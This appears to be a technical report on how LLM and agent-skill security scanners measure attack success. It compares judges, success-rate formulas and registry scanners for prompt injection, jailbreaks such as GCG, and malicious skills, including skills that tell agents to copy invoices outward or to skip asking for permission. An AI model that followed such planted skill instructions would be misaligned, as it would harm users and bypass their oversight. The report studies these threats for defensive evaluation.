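A small developer can save money by reusing evidence across frameworks. Sensiba says that ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 overlap, particularly in governance and data security, and that many companies can pursue them in parallel. A narrower scope is also cheaper, and does no harm if the report states the scope clearly. A company with three agents could certify only the one that handles customer data, as long as it doesn't display the badge next to the other two.

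## Scanning a model and judging whether attacks succeeded

A small developer that can't afford an audit can still scan its model. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) reports model fees of less than $15 for a full scan with garak, a free scanner associated with the chipmaker Nvidia. The scan produces a success rate for each kind of attack, which depends on both the model and the judge that decides whether each attack succeeded. Rating systems such as RiskRubric turn these rates into grades.

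### One scan from start to finish

To scan the email agent, its seller would first choose which attacks to run. garak has more than 190 probes, each of which sends prompts that target a particular weakness. They fall into families such as jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage, harmful content and hallucination. Prompt injection and data leakage probably matter most for an agent that reads strangers' email.

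The scanner can load prompts from a fixed collection or have another language model, the attacker model, write them during the scan. Fixed prompts let the seller run the same scan on two products. An attacker model can adapt to the product, so two scans may use quite different attacks. Some scanners, including garak, can also paraphrase, translate or encode stored prompts before sending them.

Next, the scanner sends each prompt to the target and stores the answers. By default, garak collects five answers per prompt. The target can be a bare model or the complete agent, and testing the complete agent is more useful for this seller.

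The judge labels each answer as a success or a failure for the attacker, and the scanner divides the number of successes by the number of answers. The rate depends on whether the total includes answers that the judge can't score, which garak's *Reporting* excludes. If 40 of 500 answers are successes and 100 are unscoreable, the rate is 10%. Counting the unscoreable answers as failures would give 8%.

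### Four scanners and their judges

Most of garak's judges follow fixed rules (82% in the version that Erez and colleagues used). One common rule is to search the answer for refusal phrases and count the attack as a success if there are none. Garak also has language-model judges. One checks whether the model refused, and another checks whether the answer contains harmful content that achieves the attacker's goal. If a model replies "Sure" and then gives no useful information, the attack would probably count as a success under the first of these judges but not the second.

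Microsoft's PyRIT specialises in attacks that unfold over a conversation. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) explains that an attacker model sends a message, and after each reply a judge decides whether the attack has worked and whether to continue. The judge's mistakes can therefore change the attack, since wrongly reporting success may end a conversation that was about to succeed. PyRIT's *True/False Scorers* describes fast judges that match patterns, such as leaked passwords, and slower ones that use a language model.

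Giskard, from a French company of the same name, can tailor attacks to a description of the application. Its current scanner covers prompt injection, jailbreaks and harmful content. Users can also write their own checks, either in Python code or in plain language for a language model to judge. For the email agent, a Python check could test whether a reply contains someone else's order number. A rule such as "The reply must not promise a refund" would need a language model to judge it, because a promise can be worded in many ways.

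Meta's CyberSecEval tests whether a model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks. According to the UK AI Security Institute's guide *CyberSecEval 4*, a detector searches generated code for known kinds of vulnerability. When a request asks for help with an attack, one language model analyses the answer and another classifies the analysis as benign or malicious. CyberSecEval also measures how often a model wrongly refuses harmless security questions, which is a useful check on the other results because a model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

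All four scanners send prompts and judge answers, unlike scanners that inspect the files in a package such as an agent skill.

### The same answers, two success rates

Suppose a scanner sends prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ to a model *M*, and a judge *J* gives each answer a 1 for a successful attack and a 0 for a failed one. The attack success rate is then

ASR(*M*, *J*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *J*(*x*ᵢ, *M*(*x*ᵢ))

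The attack success rate depends on both the model and the judge, so changing the judge can change the rate even if the model's answers stay the same.

In an invented example, a scanner sends requests for help with fraud to the email agent's model and saves 100 answers. A keyword judge counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack. A language-model judge and a careful human both read the whole answer.

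| Kind of answer | Number | Keyword judge | Language-model judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses with a phrase on the list | 60 | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Refuses in other words | 14 | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Misunderstands and answers off topic | 10 | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Helps | 8 | Success | Success | Success |
| Apologises, then helps | 6 | Failure | Success | Success |
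| Helps, but in encoded text | 2 | Success | Failure | Success |
| **Attack success rate** | **100** | **34%** | **14%** | **16%** |

The two automatic judges' attack success rates differ by 20 points, but the judges disagree on 32 answers. The keyword judge alone counts 26 of these as successes and the language-model judge alone counts the other six, so the disagreements partly cancel out in the overall rates. Two judges could have the same rate and still disagree about many individual answers.

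A keyword judge can also count a change in style as a change in security. If an update made the model reword 20 of its 60 standard refusals, the keyword rate would rise from 34% to 54%, even though the model refused just as often.

Suppose *α* is the true success rate, *s* is the judge's sensitivity, and *f* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

reported rate = *sα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

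When few attacks work, *f*, the share of failed attacks wrongly flagged as successes, matters most because it applies to nearly all the answers. PyRIT's *Scorer Metrics* compares several of the scanner's judges with human labels. The judge with the best F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, asks GPT-4o whether the model refused and counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. It caught 96% of the real successes, with a precision of 76% and an overall accuracy of 83%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 28% of the failures. If 10% of attacks worked, a judge with these error rates would report a success rate of about 35%.

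Another GPT-4o judge in PyRIT's list caught only 70% of the successes but, by the same calculation, flagged about 8% of the failures. It would report about 15%, which is much closer to the true rate. Its F1 is still lower because nearly half the labelled answers were successes, a far higher share than in a scan of a well-defended product. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* calls any F1 above 0.8 "excellent", and PyRIT's best judge has 0.85. A seller should therefore look up the false-alarm rate as well.

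If *s* and *f* are known, the formula can be reversed:

*α* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the judge that reports 35%, the correction gives the true rate of about 10%. It works only if the judge makes mistakes as often on the new answers as on the labelled ones.

### How often real judges disagree

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu published an early comparison of the four scanners in 2024. They ran about 5,000 adversarial prompts against four models and labelled over 1,000 answers by hand. In the worst case, garak's judges were wrong about 37% of the time when detecting successful attacks. One judge missed a success because the model left out a colon after an expected word. Another treated "unethical" as a sign of refusal in an answer that offered to produce unethical content.

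The scanners' jailbreak success rates for one model, Command R, ranged from 8% with PyRIT to 73% with garak. The rates differ because the scanners used different attacks as well as different judges. These scanners have changed considerably since 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current versions.

Erez and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier comparison, tested the effect of the judge alone. They scanned Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini with garak 0.13.2, running each scan three times at temperature zero. The scans covered 25 attack categories, with up to 100 prompts in each. They then judged the same answers, about 23,000 in all, with garak's default judges and with Grok-4.1, a language model given general instructions for recognising a successful attack.

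The default judges and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of the answers in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is right, so Erez and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.2, check the answers in the 22 categories. They gave it the attack's goal, the prompt and the answer, but not the earlier verdicts. Replacing the default judges with Grok-4.1 raised agreement with GPT-5.2 from 72% to 89%, which the paper reports as an increase in accuracy.

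The averages hide large differences between categories:

| Category | Default judges' agreement with verifier | Grok-4.1's agreement with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2% | 94% |
| Malware generation | 21% | 95% |
| Leak Replay | 88% | 79% |
| Topic | 51% | 60% |

A coin toss would agree with the verifier about half the time, so the default judge's 2% agreement for Misleading suggests that it used nearly the opposite definition of success. For Topic, neither judge did much better than a coin toss. Erez and colleagues suggest that when both judges score low, the category's success criterion may be ambiguous, and the scanner's developers should then refine or remove the category.

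The default judges did better than Grok-4.1 in four categories, including Leak Replay, so a scanner doesn't need a language model to judge every category. Replacing only the few default judges where the change helped most raised overall agreement from 72% to 82% and added 15 cents to the cost of a scan. Replacing all of them raised agreement to 89% for an extra $5.25. A majority vote of three language models reached 88%, slightly below Grok-4.1 alone, because the other two were less accurate.

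The paper also says that scores can vary by up to 33 points in either direction, a margin based on how often Grok-4.1 and the verifier disagree. If they disagree on 33% of the answers in a category, the attack success rates they produce can differ by at most 33 points, and only if every disagreement goes the same way. The actual difference is usually smaller. But the margin may exceed 33 points for some categories, since the 60% agreement for Topic would give a margin of about 40 points.

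All these accuracy figures depend on the verifier's reliability. The first author labelled 200 answers, and the verifier, GPT-5.2, agreed with 93% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.85. It wrongly counted ten failures as successes and missed four successes. This is decent evidence that the verifier is reliable overall, but the sample has only about eight answers for each of the 25 categories, and one person supplied all the labels.

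Even so, Grok-4.1 would still be the better judge on average if the verifier were wrong on 7% of all the answers. Grok-4.1's true accuracy would be between 82% and 96%, and that of the default judges between 65% and 79%. Because these ranges don't overlap, Grok-4.1 would be more accurate even if it shared many of the verifier's mistakes.

### When the judge reverses a comparison

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested eight judges on identical answers and found that a judge doesn't always treat two models alike. If it did, its attack success rates might still be useful for comparing the models even if the rates were wrong.

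They sent 520 harmful requests to each of two older open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using an attack called GCG, which adds a specially computed string of characters to each request. The first author labelled all 1,040 answers. By these labels, the attack worked on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The eight judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The table shows five of the judges.

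| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Kappa with human | Successes missed | Failures counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| Refusal keywords | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |

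Llama 2 looks more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3 under the HarmBench classifier, but less than half as vulnerable under OpenAI Moderation. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap stayed statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The other six judges scored the two models within one point of each other, so a complete reversal is probably uncommon.

The mistakes behind the reversal were systematic. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of those asked for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers, mostly refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. It evaluates only the answer, so it can flag a polite refusal to explain bomb-making. PyRIT's *Refusal Scorer* describes a similar problem with judges that rate harm on a scale.

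Overall accuracy would have hidden these problems. OpenAI Moderation made 80 mistakes on 1,040 answers, so it was 92% accurate, but a judge that called every attack a failure would have been 95% accurate with a kappa of zero.

The reported success rate also depends on the score at which an attack counts as a success. When one GPT-4o judge rated harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Researchers have used both cut-offs, so two accurate reports on the same ratings could give rates that differ by a factor of more than three.

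Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. If a model answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke, a judge that looks for compliance would count the attack as a success, but one that looks for harmful consequences wouldn't, because the joke is unlikely to deceive anyone. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Many of the others took their definition from earlier work or left it to the judge model.

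The human labels in the experiment also depend on one person's criterion, which counted compliance alone as a successful attack for severe requests, such as those about weapons, but required plausible harm for milder ones, such as those for fake news. A different criterion might change the exact error counts, but flagging refusals as successful attacks would be a mistake under almost any definition.

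Large differences were much more stable. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that edits a model's internals to stop it refusing. All eight judges scored it between 58 and 91 points higher than GCG. A buyer can probably trust the direction of a gap that large, but a difference between 4% and 5% isn't a good reason to choose one model over another.

### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that a comparison of two rates is meaningful if it has conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the rates estimate quantities that are sensible to compare, and measurement validity means that each rate is a good estimate of its quantity.

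To define an attack success rate, testers need to specify what counts as success, what attackers are trying to achieve, and the conditions they work under, such as how many attempts they get. Comparisons often go wrong because the methods get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study in which Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89% against Llama 2, compared with 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation produced 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising one, while GCG produced only one. An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time.

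Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to a Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In a separate study of 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 attempts per request, the best one reached 88% on the same model. The two studies' judges weren't identical, so the five-point gap is uncertain, but repeated attempts alone seem to explain most of that jailbreak's success.

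The same problem could mislead someone choosing an email agent. One seller might report a 20% attack success rate for single attempts, and another might report 20% for the best of five. If attempts on the first agent were independent, its best-of-five rate would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, so the second agent would be much safer.

Even when two success rates are defined the same way, they can mislead if the prompts aren't harmful. The study of 17 jailbreaks used 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for advice on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the study's ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. A high success rate on such requests mainly shows that the model answers harmless questions.

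Judges can also make different mistakes on different products. In an example from the paper, attacks on two systems each succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On one system, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the expected measured success rate is 46%. On the other, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the expected measured rate is 60%. Using the same judge for both products therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, even if it is equally accurate on each. Testers need to measure both kinds of error separately for each product.

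These conditions are hard to meet, and most buyers will never see enough data to check them. But they apply only to comparisons of rates, and the seller has to fix a confirmed attack whatever the overall rate is.

### A procedure for running and reporting a scan

Before the scan, the tester should write down what counts as a success. For the email agent, it could be any answer that reveals another customer's data. For harmful content, the tester should specify whether compliance is enough or the answer must be capable of causing harm. Wan and colleagues recommend choosing a judge whose criterion fits the tester's.

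**Label a sample by hand.** The sample should include answers that the judge counted as failures, since otherwise the tester can't find missed successes. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 2,000 answers. People check 100 of the flagged answers and find 70 real successes, then check 200 of the unflagged ones and find four. The estimated true rate is

0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 2% = 8.8%

The 95% interval runs from about 7% to 11%, counting only the uncertainty from labelling a sample. Most of that uncertainty comes from the unflagged answers, so any further labelling should focus on them. At least two people should label some of the same answers to check whether the written criterion is clear enough.

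The report should include the judge's version, cut-off and instructions. PyRIT treats a judge with a different model, prompt or temperature as a new judge and measures its performance separately. Inspect, the evaluation software from UK AISI, can apply a different judge to saved answers.

**Repeat the runs.** A report should give the success rate for one attempt and for several. If *c* of the *n* answers to a prompt are successes, the chance of at least one success among *k* answers drawn from them is

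hit@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With one success in five answers, this gives 20% for one attempt, 60% for three and 100% for five. Current versions of garak average this figure over all prompts and print it next to the ordinary rate.

Success rates should be reported with intervals. As with the 50 attacks run six times each, 100 prompts with five answers each provide less information than 500 separate prompts. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) describes such data as clustered. If the overall success rate is 20%, treating all 500 answers as independent gives a margin of about 3.5 points either way. If the five answers to each prompt always have the same outcome, the margin is about eight points. The usual remedy is to resample whole prompts, with all their answers, thousands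 of times and measure how much the rate varies. A tester who uses garak's intervals should also check whether they allow for the judge's mistakes, because garak calculates them as if the judge were perfect when it has no measured error rates.

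## Scanning agent skills and combining scanners that disagree

Unlike garak, a skill scanner can work from files alone, so a public registry can check a skill before anyone installs it. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that Koi Research audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the OpenClaw agent's public skill registry, and found 341 malicious ones, a count it later raised to 824 as the marketplace grew. Some of these skills tricked users into running malware during installation, and others stole passwords.

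### How ClawHub checks a skill

Suppose a developer submits a skill that teaches the email agent to process refunds, either by uploading the folder or by linking to its source. Three scanners inspect it. ClawHub's review program, ClawScan, combines their results with information about the skill's origin and any moderation, and gives a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. "Suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it, for example because it takes more access than it explains. ClawHub also produces a skill card that documents the skill for users. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, propose adding a digital signature, but ClawHub had not implemented one when they wrote. All the verdicts in their data came from language models.

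The first scanner, VirusTotal, submits the files to about 70 antivirus engines and checks web addresses against reputation services. It is good at recognising known malware. If the refund skill had one sentence telling the agent to copy every invoice to an outside address, VirusTotal would probably miss it, because the folder would contain no malicious program.

Static analysis searches code and text for fixed patterns, such as commands that delete files, passwords left in the code or downloads from untrusted sources. It could detect that the refund skill reads a payment key, but not whether the skill needs that key.

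SkillSpector, from NVIDIA, examines what a skill's instructions ask an agent to do and how much access they require. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. SkillSpector first applies fixed rules. Three language-model analysers then search each file for problems such as prompt injection or a mismatch between what the skill declares and what it does. Another language-model pass reviews all the findings and discards those it can't confirm. Finally, SkillSpector adds up the severity scores, increases the total if the skill contains executable scripts, and recommends against installation if the total reaches a threshold.

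None of these scanners monitors an agent as it uses the skill. By November 2026, ClawHub was also using Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, in which an agent reads the files, audits the code and reviews its own findings.

A scan done before a skill is listed covers only the files that existed at the time. ClawHub distributes skills itself, but another marketplace, Skills.sh, downloads them from their authors' GitHub repositories. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 skills on two marketplaces that pointed to seven abandoned repositories. An attacker could have registered the old account names and replaced the skills after the scan.

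Model files need scanners too, because pickle, a common Python format for saving models, can run code when loaded. *DITTO* (2026) compares a new scanner with ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling on 1,051 pickle models, 92 of them malicious. The paper's premise is that a scanner needs context to distinguish an attack from the normal steps of rebuilding a model. For MCP servers, the newest comparison is *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), which ran its own scanner and several others on the same 100 servers. Manual checks confirmed 124 of its scanner's 150 findings, or 83%. Precision can vary greatly by type of finding. In *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), another MCP scanner had a precision of 79% to 93% for problems visible in a short piece of code, such as an unrestricted version number, but only 17% to 24% for problems that depend on how the program later uses a value.

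Cisco's MCP scanner did worse in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), whose tests included servers with hidden changes. It flagged 15.9% of the attacks and 16.3% of the harmless cases, so its alarms were no help in telling whether someone had tampered with a server. The scanner sees only the list of tools a server offers, and some of the changes were in the code behind those tools.

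### How much the scanners disagree

Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners' results for 67,453 ClawHub skills as of 31 May 2026. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, or 53%. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 skills were flagged by all three.

Cohen's kappa for each pair was between 0.045 and 0.082, barely above chance. The values are low partly because the scanners flag skills at different rates. SkillSpector flagged 49% of the skills, VirusTotal 8% and static analysis 7%. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal flagged, the two would have disagreed on 41% of all skills. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the paper's counts.

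| Pair | Kappa | Highest possible kappa at these alarm rates | Overlap, as a share of the less active scanner's flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 0.054 | 0.91 | 13% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 0.045 | 0.16 | 63% |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 0.082 | 0.14 | 79% |

SkillSpector flagged nearly four-fifths of the skills that static analysis flagged, so those two agree more than their kappa suggests. VirusTotal and static analysis disagreed more strikingly, flagging similar numbers of skills but mostly different ones. SkillSpector was the source of 91% of the single-scanner alarms, so the 81.9% figure mainly reflects how often SkillSpector flags a skill.

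Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they detect different risks. They point to how the alarms vary with ClawScan's verdict:

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flags | Static analysis flags | SkillSpector flags | No scanner flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4% | 3% | 33% | 63% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 13% | 12% | 75% | 21% |
| Malicious | 206 | 73% | 13% | 7% | 24% |

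VirusTotal flags most of the malicious skills, and SkillSpector flags most of the suspicious ones. SkillSpector often flags capabilities that a skill openly uses. For example, it gave its top risk score of 100 to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files through the user's own login session. ClawScan rated the same skill clean because it discloses what it does.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because ClawScan receives the scanners' results before it issues a verdict. A VirusTotal detection may have caused the malicious verdict that it appears to predict.

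Other scanners disagree in much the same way. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh: the marketplace's three scanners, Cisco's Skill Scanner and their own analysis with GPT-5.3. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills. Of these, 6,032 were flagged by just one scanner and 33 by all five.

Some of this disagreement could be about names, since one scanner may use "supply chain attack" for what another labels "data exfiltration". Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skill or Threat?* by translating the scanners' categories into a common scheme, which includes the mechanism by which each threat works, and counting each mechanism once per skill. When they compared four scanners on 386 marketplace skills, 79.9% of the mechanisms were reported by only one scanner. With three scanners and 317 malicious skills, the figure was 82.4%.

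Most of the disagreement therefore remains after translation, though these percentages probably overstate it. In one malicious skill, Cisco's scanner and another called Caterpillar flagged the same command, which downloads a script and runs it. Cisco's label translates to "dependency manipulation" and Caterpillar's to "code execution", so one shared finding counts as two.

### What human reviewers found

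In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human labels. They found 276 skills whose files exactly matched an archived copy, and drew a weighted sample of 180 to represent them. Two annotators labelled the sample without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They counted a skill as a problem if it raised a definite concern that warranted human review, such as a risk to privacy or money, whether or not it was malicious.

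| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61% | 81% | 67% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 95% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 85% | 51% |

One way to catch more problems is to flag a skill whenever any scanner raises an alarm. The calculation below uses the paper's figures but does not appear in the paper.

Let *P* be the number of problem skills among the 276. The language-model scanner correctly flags 0.611*P* of them and wrongly flags 0.187(276 − *P*) acceptable skills. Its precision is then

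0.611*P* / (0.611*P* + 0.187(276 − *P*)) = 0.674

This gives *P* ≈ 107, and the other two scanners' rates give the same answer. At least one scanner flagged 122 of the 276 skills, and none flagged the other 154. By the human labels, 24% of those 154, or about 37, were problems that every scanner missed. Flagging on any alarm therefore has

sensitivity = (107 − 37) / 107 ≈ 65%

specificity = (154 − 37) / (276 − 107) ≈ 69%

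If the scanners' errors had been independent, the result would have been

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 0.61)(1 − 0.22)(1 − 0.25) ≈ 77%

specificity = 0.813 × 0.954 × 0.845 ≈ 66%

The combined sensitivity of 65% also counts against the idea that the scanners detect different risks. The language-model scanner alone found 61% of the problems, so static analysis and VirusTotal added only 4 percentage points. If each scanner had found different problems, their shares would have added up to 61% + 22% + 25% = 108%, enough to cover every problem. In this pool, the scanners mostly found the same problems and missed the same ones, so counting scanners, as RiskRubric's confidence index does, would overstate the evidence.

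The extra flags from the other two scanners were also mostly false. The language-model scanner flagged about 97 skills, of which 65 were real problems. The other two added about 25 flags, of which only four or five were. Choosing 25 skills at random from those the language-model scanner had passed would have found about six real problems.

The 65% estimate has a margin of about five points either way. The estimates also cover only the 276 skills whose archived copies happened to match, not the whole registry. Perhaps most importantly, the pool may contain little outright malware. Across the registry, VirusTotal labelled 4,643 skills suspicious and only 210 malicious, so this comparison may hardly have tested malware detection, which is what VirusTotal does best.

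### One scanner with two very different scores

Cisco's Skill Scanner applies fixed rules and traces how data moves through a skill's code, and users can add a language model. Two tests without the language model gave very different results. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reported that the scanner caught 91% of malicious skills but also flagged 55% of harmless ones. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported that it caught 6.5% of malicious skills and flagged 0.4% of harmless ones.

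| | Truong-Le and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the scanner received | The skill, including its scripts | The main instruction file only |
| What counted as an alarm | One finding of any severity | A finding rated high or critical |
| Test set | 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills | 1,501 malicious and 447 harmless skills |
| Malicious skills caught | 91% | 6.5% |
| Harmless skills flagged | 55% | 0.4% |

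The cut-off explains part of the gap. When Wang and colleagues also counted medium-severity findings, the share of malicious skills the scanner caught in their full benchmark rose from 6.4% to 12.7%, and false alarms rose from 0.8% to 2.5%. Truong-Le and colleagues counted every finding. In their test set, the median number of findings was one for both malicious and harmless skills, so a cut-off of one was bound to flag many of both.

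The missing scripts probably matter too. Yang and colleagues gave the scanner whole skills but used the strict cut-off, and it caught 36% of the malicious skills and flagged 12% of the harmless ones. But they used a different test set, and the choice of skills can change the result as much as the settings do. In one of their seven collections, where the attacks are written in plain language instead of code, the same version caught only 7.5%. Wang and colleagues also ran the scanner with an older version of a pattern-matching library than it requires, which may have lowered their figures.

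No experiment varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. Yang and colleagues scanned whole skills and used the scanner's own blocking rule, so their figures are probably the best guide to normal use of the version without a language model.

Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. This table shows results for five of them. Some results are ranges because the researchers ran each detector that uses a language model with three different models.

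| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own static engine | 7% | 0% |
| Cisco, rules only | 36% | 12% |
| Cisco with a language model | 88–95% | 17–18% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 52% | 17% |
| SkillSpector with a language model | 69–94% | 7–22% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 80–88% | 7–14% |
| skill-vetter | 92–95% | 6–31% |

A language model clearly helps in this test, but the choice of model matters. When Truong-Le and colleagues added a small one to Cisco's scanner, the scanner flagged more harmless skills (67%) and caught fewer malicious ones (85%) than it did without the model.

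The best result came from skill-vetter, a set of instructions that guides a coding agent through a security review. With its best model, it caught 93% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. But if 0.3% of ClawHub's 67,453 skills were malicious, in line with ClawScan's verdicts, skill-vetter would catch about 190 of them and wrongly flag about 4,200 harmless skills, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

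The SkillSpector rows also bear on whether it can detect malware. In the ClawHub data, it flagged only 7% of the skills with a malicious verdict, but with the right model it caught 94% of the malicious skills here. The two sets of skills differ, so these rates aren't directly comparable. However, Koc and colleagues list bundled code that SkillSpector doesn't inspect as one of its limitations in ClawHub's pipeline, while Yang and colleagues had it inspect every file. What looks like specialisation may partly reflect which files the registry gives the scanner.

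### Different risks or plain error?

Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind false alarms. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to passwords, keys or local data, and almost half of these described a skill using a service normally. For example, a detector blocked a skill that makes phone calls for its user because it sent an access key back to the company that issued it. The refund skill could trigger the same alarm by logging in to the payment company. The maintainers of the skill library in *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) found this mistake often enough to document it as a systematic false alarm.

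Many of the misses were also plain mistakes rather than attacks the scanner couldn't detect. AI-Infra-Guard missed 412 malicious skills over its three runs, and in 324 of those cases it had detected the threat and then dismissed it. For skill-vetter, the figure was 151 of 177.

In other cases, scanners miss a risk because nobody designed them to look for it. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) studied instructions that loosen human oversight, for example by telling an agent not to ask for permission. Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector together caught 51% of these instructions with a precision of 28%, and often flagged instructions that tighten oversight instead. When the researchers had the language model behind the scanners look for loosened oversight instead of malice, its F1 rose to 0.65, compared with 0.36 for the best scanner set-up.

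Missing context also causes false alarms, because a skill that looks dangerous alone may make sense as part of a larger project. Holzbauer and colleagues took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged, and had a language model compare each one with the documentation and code in its GitHub repository. Of 2,887 skills, only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious. The check cost about one cent per skill.

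This suggests that most of the alarms were false, but 0.52% probably underestimates the real problems. It counts only the 15 cases where the skill fitted its repository but the repository itself looked suspicious. Another 121 cases, or 4.2%, had a low context score, which can mean that the skill fits its project poorly, as a malicious skill hidden in an innocent project might. An attacker can also write a convincing project around a malicious skill. Two researchers inspected 18 of the flagged repositories and judged them all benign, but a sample that small can rule out only a malicious share above about 15%. The method also doesn't work for ClawHub, whose skills come without a GitHub repository.

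Specialisation and error therefore each explain part of the disagreement. Antivirus engines and a language model that reads instructions detect different things, and a registry that dropped VirusTotal could lose much of its protection against known malware. But when humans decided what counted as a problem, the scanners' findings overlapped heavily, and adding scanners mostly added false alarms. For the broad class of concerns that Xiong and Zhang studied, error seems to explain more of the disagreement than specialisation does.

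### Choosing a rule for combining scanners

The human labels also allow estimates for other rules for combining scanners. The table, again calculated from Xiong and Zhang's figures, gives ranges where the scanners' individual rates don't determine how often their alarms coincide. The last row assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Rule for flagging a skill | Problems caught | Acceptable skills passed |
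|---|---|---|
| The language-model scanner raises an alarm | 61% | 81% |
| Any scanner raises an alarm | 65% | 69% |
| At least two raise an alarm | 21–43% | 92–96% |
| All three raise an alarm | At most 21% | At least 96% |
| People decide whenever the scanners disagree | 65% | At least 96% |

Flagging a skill when any scanner raises an alarm catches slightly more problems than using the language-model scanner alone, but it causes about 20 more false alarms among the 169 acceptable skills. That might be reasonable if a flag only prompts a second look, but such a flag would be a poor reason to remove a skill automatically.

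Majority voting, by contrast, greatly reduces false alarms but misses more than half the problems, because two weak scanners can outvote a better one. Requiring all three to agree misses even more. Under either rule, an unusual attack that only one scanner can detect would always get through.

Human review of disputes looks best in the table. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 listings they all covered, or 38%. ClawHub grew by about 350 listings a day in spring 2026. If scanners disagreed on the same share of new listings and each review took ten minutes, the disputes would require about 22 hours of review a day, or roughly three full-time reviewers. That seems affordable for a large registry, although new versions of existing skills would add to the load, and reviewing the 23,702 existing disputes would take about 4,000 hours.

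Reviewing only the skills that scanners disagree on can't raise sensitivity above 65%, because reviewers never see the problems that every scanner missed. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the skills that every scanner passed, as they would when checking a judge.

Instead of counting alarms, a registry can also combine the evidence behind them. Truong-Le and colleagues gave the same language-model reviewers different kinds of evidence about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Some of the evidence came from a sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent tried each skill while safety rules blocked harmful actions.

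| Evidence the reviewers received | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's content | 68% | 21 of 60 |
| Content and static findings | 35% | 3 of 60 |
| Content and sandbox records | 79% | 5 of 60 |
| Content, static findings and sandbox records | 85% | 5 of 60 |

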